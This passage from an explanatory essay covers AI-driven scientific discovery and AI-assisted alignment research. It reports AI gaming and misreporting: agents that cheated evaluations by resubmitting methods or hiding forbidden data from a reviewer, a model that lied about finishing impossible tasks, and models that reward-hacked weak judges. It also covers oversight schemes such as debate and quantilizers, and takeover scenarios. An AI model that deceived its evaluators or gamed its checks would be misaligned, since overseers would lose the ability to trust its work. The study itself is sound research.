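About 5% of the training molecules were active, compared with 52% of the 99 that the network recommended. The two collections differed, so the network may not deserve credit for the whole improvement. But an increase like this can decide whether a laboratory can afford a search at all. The following table assumes that each test succeeds independently with the same probability:

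| Share of candidates that work | Average tests per success | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% (halicin training set) | 19.5 | 57 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 22.6% | 4.4 | 12 |
| 35.1% | 2.8 | 7 |
| 51.5% (halicin top 99) | 1.9 | 5 |

The middle rows come from a newer use of AI, designing small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports success rates of 22.6% to 35.1% for Claude's designs, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical industry project. The project succeeded even though most of the designs failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that two outside firms made and tested the proteins, a stage that still takes weeks however fast the software is. Outside testing makes the figures more credible, since Anthropic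 had an interest in a good result.

Experiments also produce false positives. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 molecules, five of which work, and its test wrongly passes 2% of the others. About 20 molecules that don't work will pass along with the five that do, so four out of five apparent discoveries will be false. Repeating the test on those 25 molecules should remove nearly all the false ones if the errors are random. If the test has a consistent fault, such as a contaminated batch of chemicals, the false ones may pass again, and only a different kind of test will expose them.

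A wrong suggestion from the network that identified halicin could waste an afternoon in the laboratory. Giving the suggested molecule to patients could do more harm, so researchers normally test a drug in dishes and animals first, and then in small groups of volunteers. Each stage limits the effects of mistakes made in the previous one. A doctor who acts immediately on a chatbot's suggestion skips all these stages.

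### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Its best-known result concerns pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. These pieces travel in a virus-like shell but need a tail to enter a cell, and they take that tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years asking why identical pieces turn up in different species. They had found that a piece can use tails from several kinds of phage, each suited to different bacteria, but they had not published this.

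The team gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem. Two days later, it returned hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched the team's answer. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

The co-scientist had help from the team's earlier work, however. In 2023 the team had stated in the title of a paper that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread, and *New Scientist* reported that the system had received that paper. Penadés agreed that the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had combined them. The remaining step was to suppose that the tails could come from phages of other species. The researchers had at first assumed that the DNA could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell.

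The co-scientist took a useful step that experts had missed for a time, but popular accounts were wrong to claim that it reproduced a decade of research in two days. Much of the team's work had been experiments showing that the hypothesis was true, which the co-scientist did not attempt. A group without those results would still have had to test the several plausible hypotheses it received.

### Claude and the repeated DNA

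On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced a finding that the company said its agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The finding came from a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search genetic databases with software that sorts sequences by features chosen beforehand. This software misses any oddity that those features do not cover, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They wanted to know whether a language model could notice such an oddity.

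About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They identified more than 200,000 of the enzymes and narrowed these to 3,500 candidates, then to 20, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. One agent, reading the DNA beside an enzyme's gene in a bacteriophage, noticed a unit of about 200 letters that repeated many times. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then studied the system, which they called ART, in the laboratory.

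Nobody yet knows what ART does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Parts of the system were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had described such an enzyme in one large phage, along with an adjacent stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic claimed to be the first to recognise the repeats in that DNA, link them to a neighbouring gene and identify the three parts as one system.

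A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he had already discovered the enzymes in 2022 and that his group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carries the *New York Times* report of his claim. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

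Mestre thinks that either information from his research reached the model in training or, more probably, Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove that it did. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

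Both sides could be right about most of this. Research groups often reach the same result independently, especially when they study the same public data, and Mestre says both groups here used data from the same 2022 experiment. If his drafts contain what he says, his group found ART first, and Anthropic's result was new to the operator but not novel. That would not show that Claude relied on his drafts. How much credit Claude deserves is a separate question. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks Claude's decisions about what was interesting in the data were a real advance over following detailed instructions.

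### Testing a claim of novelty

Experiments can show whether a finding is true, but showing who had it first requires dated records. Published papers are the easiest to find, though a search must include work that describes the same finding in other words. Researchers who want to keep a manuscript private can publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Changing one letter of the manuscript would change the hash, so they can later reveal the file and show that they had written it by the time they published the hash.

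It is harder to establish whether the system used earlier work. A model cannot have been trained on a document written after its training data ended. But developers often train a model in several stages with different cut-off dates, and an agent with a search tool can read newer documents. To test Mestre's suspicion, Anthropic could run the same search with a model whose training data ended before he uploaded anything. If that model found the repeats, Claude would not have needed his drafts. If it failed, that might only be because older models are less capable.

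Yoon and colleagues also say that their logs of the agents' work show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they trace this to signals inside the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how the agent spotted the pattern, but weaker evidence of why it considered the pattern important, because something in its training could have influenced that judgement without appearing in the logs.

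Testing an AI on questions whose answers are known but unpublished avoids most of these problems. Penadés asked the co-scientist such a question, but a single success is weak evidence of how often it is right, and people are less likely to publicise failures. A better test would collect many unpublished findings from different laboratories, register the questions beforehand and report every attempt. The questions would need careful wording, because a description of the problem can give away much of the answer.

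Tests with sealed answers can only use results that somebody has already found. A system that passes has shown that it can reach results it had not seen, but none of those results are new. In *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*, Anthropic says it would like to evaluate models on problems that people have not solved, such as how the diabetes drug metformin works. That question has no answer key, so only new experiments could show whether a model's explanation was correct.

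### Known weapons and new ones

The same difficulty arises when the new result would be a weapon. Anthropic's safety policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses CB-2 if it can help a well-funded team create a new kind by replacing the rare specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit.

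These thresholds concern different attackers. The knowledge needed for a known weapon already exists, so the danger is that a model will give it to many people who could not have used it before. Far fewer groups could attempt a new weapon, but defenders might have no test, treatment or control list that covers it. A developer cannot list the dangerous answers in advance, so it may need stricter limits on general biological research to guard against CB-2.

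In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1, and treated Mythos 5.1 as if it did. It concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, but still restricted access to some biological research abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, reaches the same conclusions about that model.

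Evaluators can check a model's answers about a known weapon against what specialists already know. This method is imperfect, and Anthropic intends to drop one automatic test whose scorer may reject answers that would work and accept others that would not. For a new weapon, there is no expected answer to compare against, and finding out whether the model's answer works would require building the weapon. No responsible evaluator will do that, so Anthropic used safer substitutes.

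Some of these tests were blind, like CASP. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished measurements of harmless biological sequences and asked models to predict the results or design better sequences. On a task that 57 people had attempted, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 matched the top performers in the American labour market. In another exercise, teams of specialists and teams of generalists used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and one team of generalists received the highest mark for innovation.

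Mythos 5.1 did well on the measurable substitutes. Anthropic's conclusion that it falls short of CB-2 rests mainly on the opinions of experts who worked with it. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, tended to return to the same design and gave over-optimistic plans. It also misreported some published findings, and users needed expertise to catch its mistakes. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist. Anthropic admits that the experts mostly used a version without the usual safety training, in which these weaknesses may have been worse, and that this modestly reduces its confidence.

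Experts can also fail to recognise a good new idea, as the commentators on AlphaGo's move 37 did, and they see only a small sample of what a model can produce. If a model has a valuable new idea in one session out of 950, someone who watches ten sessions has about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a team that runs thousands will probably get several. The enzyme search does not give a real success rate, because its agents were examining different data. Anthropic credits Mythos 5 with noticing the repeats, although it had placed the model below CB-2 partly for weak ideas. The two claims are compatible, since spotting one oddity in a huge database is very different from planning a research programme. But a panel's judgement of typical answers may be a poor guide to the best answer in a large search, particularly if the searcher has a laboratory that can discard the rest.

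### Capabilities that nobody thought to test

CB-1 and CB-2 at least give evaluators something to look for. A model may also have dangerous abilities that nobody has listed. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported such a case with their own drug-design software. The software normally avoided toxic molecules. When a conference on weapons control asked the scientists to consider misuse, they had it seek toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored as highly toxic, including some known nerve agents. They had worked in the field for years and wrote that they had never considered the possibility. They made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would be as poisonous as the software predicted.

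The software had not changed overnight, but its makers had learned nothing about this use from years of ordinary testing because they had never asked about it. Similarly, OpenAI learned only after its ExploitGym tests that hundreds of its agents could organise an attack together. Passing every test on a list is evidence about the abilities tested and closely related ones.

Evaluators can discover more of a model's abilities by asking people from many fields to try it without a script. They can also check records of its work for anything strange, and release it to a small group before a large one. Limiting what the model can access also helps, because the limits apply even to abilities nobody has discovered.

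Yoon and colleagues' complaint about software that sorts DNA by preset features applies equally to a fixed set of safety tests. Evaluators could try the same remedy and have AI agents read other agents' records for oddities. The evaluators would then have to work out what the oddities mean. Anthropic's agents found the repeated DNA in less than a day, but its scientists announced the discovery without knowing what the repeats are for.

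## AI-written research and plans that people must judge

People cannot always test AI-written work in a laboratory or check it with a proof checker such as Lean. If an AI writes a government a plan to reform its schools, or writes a company an argument that its next AI system is safe, someone has to read the work and decide whether to accept it. If the AI knows more than the reader, the reader may approve something harmful and learn of the mistake only when the harm appears.

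### The argument that nobody can check a strong plan

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. It appears on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A very capable AI considers options that people would not think of, so they cannot go through all the possibilities themselves.
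2. A plan has its effects in the real world, which people only partly understand. They cannot tell from reading the plan whether its consequences will be good.
3. If people could not have made the plan themselves, it depends on something that the AI knows and they do not. Their own knowledge is then not enough to work out everything the plan will do.
4. If people can trace every effect of an AI's plans beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

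People therefore cannot check any plan that is strong enough to matter. This argument is better than the numbered one about insight because it explains why a checker might fail, rather than only noting that there is no answer key. It does not apply to formal proofs, but Yudkowsky is talking about actions.

People also do not normally need to trace every effect of a plan. Nobody can foresee everything a new railway line will do to the towns along it, but engineers can establish that its bridges will carry the trains. To approve a plan safely, people have to rule out the effects they could not accept. That may take much less knowledge than predicting all the others, although they could still overlook a danger they had never heard of.

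Yudkowsky adds two premises that make the problem deadly. One is that the AI author may be trying to deceive its readers. He points out that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan written by a hostile person as clever as themselves, let alone by a cleverer machine. The other is that whoever first builds a very powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a "pivotal act" and thinks everything depends on that single act. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would need.

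He says most of the danger comes from having no second chance. He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts.

An example shows how much depends on these two premises. Suppose an AI designs a mosquito that should end malaria, and no biologist can predict everything it will do to other species. If the AI is honest, the biologists can ask what might go wrong and investigate that first. They can also release the mosquitoes on one island and watch for two years. A dishonest AI could give false answers and design a mosquito whose harmful trait appears only after ten years, so the trial would not reveal it. Other plans cannot be tested on a small scale first, such as a plan to disable every rival's computers in one night.

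### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their operators intend), replied that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in nearly every field of research it is much easier to check something than to produce it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that they would never have had. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains the known evidence far more easily than they could have invented it. People who could not build a quantum computer can test whether a finished one works. Verifying software takes less effort than writing it if the reviewer can run it, ask for explanations and demand good tests.

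Christiano expected the same to hold for philosophy and for ideas about alignment, though he acknowledged that the evidence there was less objective. He also addressed deception, arguing that a company that tries its hardest to make chips customers will think useful will typically make useful chips, because useless ones that pass every test are harder to produce. Even if a company managed to produce them, a rival could expose the fraud more easily than the company had committed it.

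Most of these examples involve running the product or comparing a theory with data. People judge less reliably when they have only an argument to read. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. His mistake was an honest one, yet mathematicians accepted the proof for 11 years before one of them found the gap.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that people fail to recognise good work even when they can use the product every day. He thinks most things in his house have flaws that he would have paid to avoid but did not notice when he bought them. One example is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows cool air into the room, which the buyer can feel, but it also pushes indoor air out through the hose, so warm air leaks in from outside. Buyers do not know to look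 for this, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to get work that is bad in similarly hidden ways.

He adds that sometimes even hindsight does not help. If a hundred workers each make one part of a product and the product fails, the worker who made one connector may never learn whether that connector was at fault. A mathematical proof would not settle which fridge suits him best either, because he does not understand his own preferences well enough to check the proof's assumptions.

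Christiano and Wentworth could both be right about many cases, because Christiano compares the effort of checking with the effort of producing, while Wentworth asks whether checking catches what matters. Reviewing a paper may take a hundredth of the work of writing it and still miss its worst mistake. Wentworth's examples of household goods mostly show missed improvements, though. His fridge presumably keeps food cold, and he is better off with it than if he had tried to build one. Buyers also benefit from safety rules and other people's complaints, which would not help someone judge a kind of plan that nobody had tried.

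The philosopher Joe Carlsmith narrows the disagreement by dividing alignment research into three kinds. Some only has to raise a measured score. Much of it resembles ordinary science, in which researchers predict the result of an experiment and then run it. Alignment researchers have better access to an AI model than a biologist has to a brain, since they can read and change any number inside it. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, meaning arguments that neither experiments nor formal methods can yet test. An overall case that a new system is safe usually includes such arguments. People have to judge them by thinking them through, and philosophers and political commentators have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

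An idea can move from one category to another. Einstein's general theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it also gave the right value for a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Carlsmith hopes that AI will first automate the research people can test, and that the results will help them with the rest. He also notes that people can judge a process as well as a product. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still find out who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. This works because human authors have reputations and colleagues, which a new AI model lacks. Its developers can still study how they trained it.

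### A good reviewer with too many bad proposals

Even a reviewer who is usually right can approve mostly bad work. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 AI-written proposals, of which 50 are good, and its reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. She accepts 45 good proposals and 95 bad ones, so only 32% of the accepted proposals are good. If the AI learns to make bad proposals more convincing and she accepts 30% of them, that share falls to 14%.

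A second reviewer could help if both have to approve a proposal:

| Reviewing | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who passes 10% of bad proposals | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| One reviewer, who passes 30% of bad proposals | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Two reviewers, who each pass 30% and make independent mistakes | About 41 | About 86 | 32% |
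| Two reviewers, who each pass 30% and make the same mistakes | 45 | 285 | 14% |

The second reviewer makes up for the more convincing authors only if she notices faults that the first reviewer misses, and two copies of one AI model might miss the same faults.

An AI can learn to make its work look convincing without meaning to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how this could happen. If developers train a model on reviewers' approval, training discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. The remaining errors may also be unlike human errors. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing impossible programming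 tasks in 29% of samples.

Combining correct studies can mislead people too. Suppose three studies find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but may be as high as 10% if they rely on the same doubtful assumption. AI-written studies may share more assumptions than human ones, because the same model can write hundreds of them. A company that treats them as independent could become far too confident, even though the uncertainty stated in each study is correct.

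Other sciences have recovered from bad judgements by continuing to experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, since releasing a dangerous AI by mistake might be catastrophic. This is a serious concern for very capable systems, but less so for current ones, whose failures have already led companies to change how they test and train models. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, theirs does not depend on a deceptive author, but it does depend on a mistake so severe that people cannot learn from it in time.

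### Automated research with a score to improve

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI does alignment research. One line of work started in 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked what happens when a weak model teaches a stronger one. They used this to imitate people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The weak model labelled examples, with some mistakes, and the strong model trained on the labels. The measure of success, called the performance gap recovered, is:

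(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score comes from training the student on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and its best possible score is 80, the student has recovered 15/20, or 75%, of the gap. Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but it recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

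In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found better ways to do this kind of training. Two of its researchers had spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the agents' best method on new data, which were 94% for mathematics and 47% for programming. According to The Decoder, the results disappeared in production, so a high score on small models was a poor guide to whether the method would be useful.

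Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider set of problems and checked the results more thoroughly. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it:

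1. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and explained it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests.
4. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

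Improvement on each test was measured as the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method closed, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two tests, a method that closed 90% of the distance on one and 40% on the other would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. If it closed nothing on the second test, it would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by improving on a single test.

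For all ten behaviours, the top method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. In nearly every case, the selected method reduced the behaviour when an automated auditor tried to provoke it in conversation. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. People could judge the methods by measuring whether the bad behaviour became rarer, without having to predict them or know why they worked.

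The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the distance on deception and the people closed 20%. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. Two of the three also worked for Anthropic or took part in its fellows program, so the company had an interest in the outcome.

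Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance. In others, agents tried to hide forbidden training data from the reviewer, but none of those attempts reached the top three. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, however, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation.

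They also tried having a weaker model help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The result scored 65% in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is promising, but the audits that measured the result had also guided the search. Behaviour the audits did not cover could have stayed the same or become worse.

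### Open-ended questions and experts' verdicts

The agents did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data an AI model can handle. Claude had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time for each question. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

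The reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature well, fixed broken machines and run hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after one small test, and then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals from inside a model before concluding that no useful signal existed. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar faults.

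The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures support Wentworth, since the reviewers were researchers in the field and no deceptive AI was trying to mislead them.

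Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers read the agents' drafts. Claude never recommended accepting its own work, and its reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. This is at most weak support for Christiano. The model could apparently recognise faults in papers that it could not write well, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The AI reviews also listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agent treated them all alike, adding warnings to its claims when it should have started again. The reviews' failure to show which criticisms mattered is close to Wentworth's complaint about buyers.

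Automated reviewers can be far more generous. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), one gave 39 papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45, which falls between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at another leading conference. The gap of 0.25 between the two human groups is much smaller than the typical variation among Claude Code's own papers (a standard deviation of 0.70), so a score like this is weak evidence of whether an expert would accept a particular paper.

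### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not do or fully check unaided. In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed one called debate. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who is right. The judge does not have to find the flaw in a bad argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out. Debate therefore depends on Christiano's claim that exposing a deception is easier than constructing it.

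*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of debate in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles with known solutions. In three of five pairs of stronger and weaker models, the judge assessed answers better with a critic than with the proposer alone. Scores for those three pairs, which give equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by about 14 to 16 points with the main instructions. The other two pairs showed no clear change.

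In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the other pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

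In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. An improvement of that size would help the overworked reviewer, but not enough. If criticism cut the share of bad proposals she accepts from 30% to 20%, only 19% of the proposals she accepts would be good, up from 14%.

Judging finished answers is easier than training a model on the judge's verdicts, because the training invites reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. They knew the right answers but kept them out of the training, so they could see when the judge was wrong.

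Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained it as both author and critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The steadier accuracy matters more than this small gain, because developers who lack the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

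The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In early trials its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, though they acknowledge that some real flaws take longer to explain. They could recognise the problem because they knew the correct answers. Without such answers, someone running a debate about economic policy might take the critic's repeated wins as a sign that the proposals were bad.

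Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used people as judges. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement on subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They chose once before and once after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. In a debate, two copies of the model defended the two statements. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who defended one of them. The researchers also tried weaker AI models as judges:

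| Judge | Arguments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but guessing could account for much of it. A judge who guesses between two statements is right half the time, so if the debates had merely confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. Only the last eight points, from 50% to 58%, suggest that they learned which statement was true. The people who questioned one adviser started at 51%, so confusion could not have raised their accuracy. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but their own statistical test does not support that claim. Groups that combined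 their answers in a weighted vote did better, rising from 46% to 65%.

### Which premises these experiments test

The work by Chen and colleagues suggests that people can check a plan without understanding it, but only for problems they already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents would have nothing to work towards if a new model failed in a way nobody had written a test for. The step in Yudkowsky's argument about unknown effects in the world therefore remains open. None of the other experiments tests that step either, because their questions had known answers or concerned papers that would have no effect until someone acted on them.

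His premise about deception has been partly tested. Some of Carro's debaters argued for false statements, and Kenton's model learned to mislead its judge. But Carro's judges knew that one of the two statements was false, and the reader of a real plan would have no such warning. No model in these experiments tried to hide a purpose of its own from people over a long period. The premise about a single decisive act is untested, since a bad method in Chen's experiment wasted only half an hour on one chip and the agents could try again.

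The result that best supports Christiano is that critics helped when they were better than the judge and the judge checked their claims. But he claimed that checking work is easier than doing it in nearly every field, including philosophy, and experiments on programs and puzzles cannot establish that. Wentworth can point to the conference reviewers who disagreed and to the agents that could not tell serious criticisms from minor ones. His deeper claim, that people often do not know what they want from the work, remains untested because every experiment began with someone stating the question.

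Researchers could learn more by having an AI write safety studies, some with a deliberate, well-hidden mistake, and asking reviewers which ones to accept. This would replace the invented 30% in the reviewer example with a measured rate, and repeating the test with critics would show how much they help. But the researchers could plant only flaws that they or their AI could devise, so reviewers who did well might still miss flaws in a more capable author's work.

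## Proposals for useful systems with limited freedom

If reviewers may miss the flaws in an AI's plan, its operator can instead limit which plans the AI can choose, or what can happen once someone accepts one. Researchers have proposed several designs that do this. Each can do less than an unrestricted system, but its protection still works when nobody notices that an output is bad.

### Quantilizers

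An optimiser picks whichever action scores highest, even one that exploits a fault in the score. In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI published a gentler rule called quantilization. It needs a *trusted distribution*, which gives a probability to each action the system could take. The distribution might, for example, describe how likely a competent person would be to take each action. The system then does three things:

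1. It ranks the actions by score.
2. It keeps the best-scoring fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the top 1%, and discards the rest.
3. It picks at random from what it kept, with the same relative probabilities as before.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but searching as hard as possible for a high score might turn up only bad apples.

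The rule limits how much harm the system can be expected to do. Write *T*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the system keeps have a total probability of *q* under *T*, so it divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. The discarded actions get a probability of 0. For every action, therefore:

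*Q*(*a*) ≤ *T*(*a*) / *q*

Let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

If people acting normally would cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would cause it at most once in ten thousand, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why.

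The first inequality applies equally to good actions. An insight that people would reach once in a billion tries appears at most once in ten million, so the limit on harm is also a limit on novelty:

| *q* | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster | Highest chance of a one-in-a-billion insight | Candidates drawn for each one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 million | 2 |
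| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

Changing *q* raises or lowers both limits together, so the operator can improve the trade-off between them only by finding a better distribution. An idea that the general public would have once in a billion tries might occur to a specialist once in a thousand, so a quantilizer based on specialists could find it quite often.

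The bound also doesn't help if bad actions are common to begin with. In the earlier example, where 1% of programs exploited the scorer and outscored all the others, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would submit an exploit 10% of the time, however long it searched. With *q* = 0.01 it would always submit one, because exploits would make up the entire top 1%.

The random choice in the last step is essential. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that other ways of combining imitation with optimisation lack this protection. A system that maximises a weighted sum of its score and how human its action looks may choose the same action every time. If a person would take that action once in a billion decisions, the system makes it a billion times as likely, and the expected harm from it grows by the same factor.

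Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one task, a one-legged robot had to travel forwards without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forwards. An optimiser, a program trained to maximise the score, made the robot lean until it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring recordings of people doing the tasks, and they beat the optimisers on the true measure of success in all three tasks.

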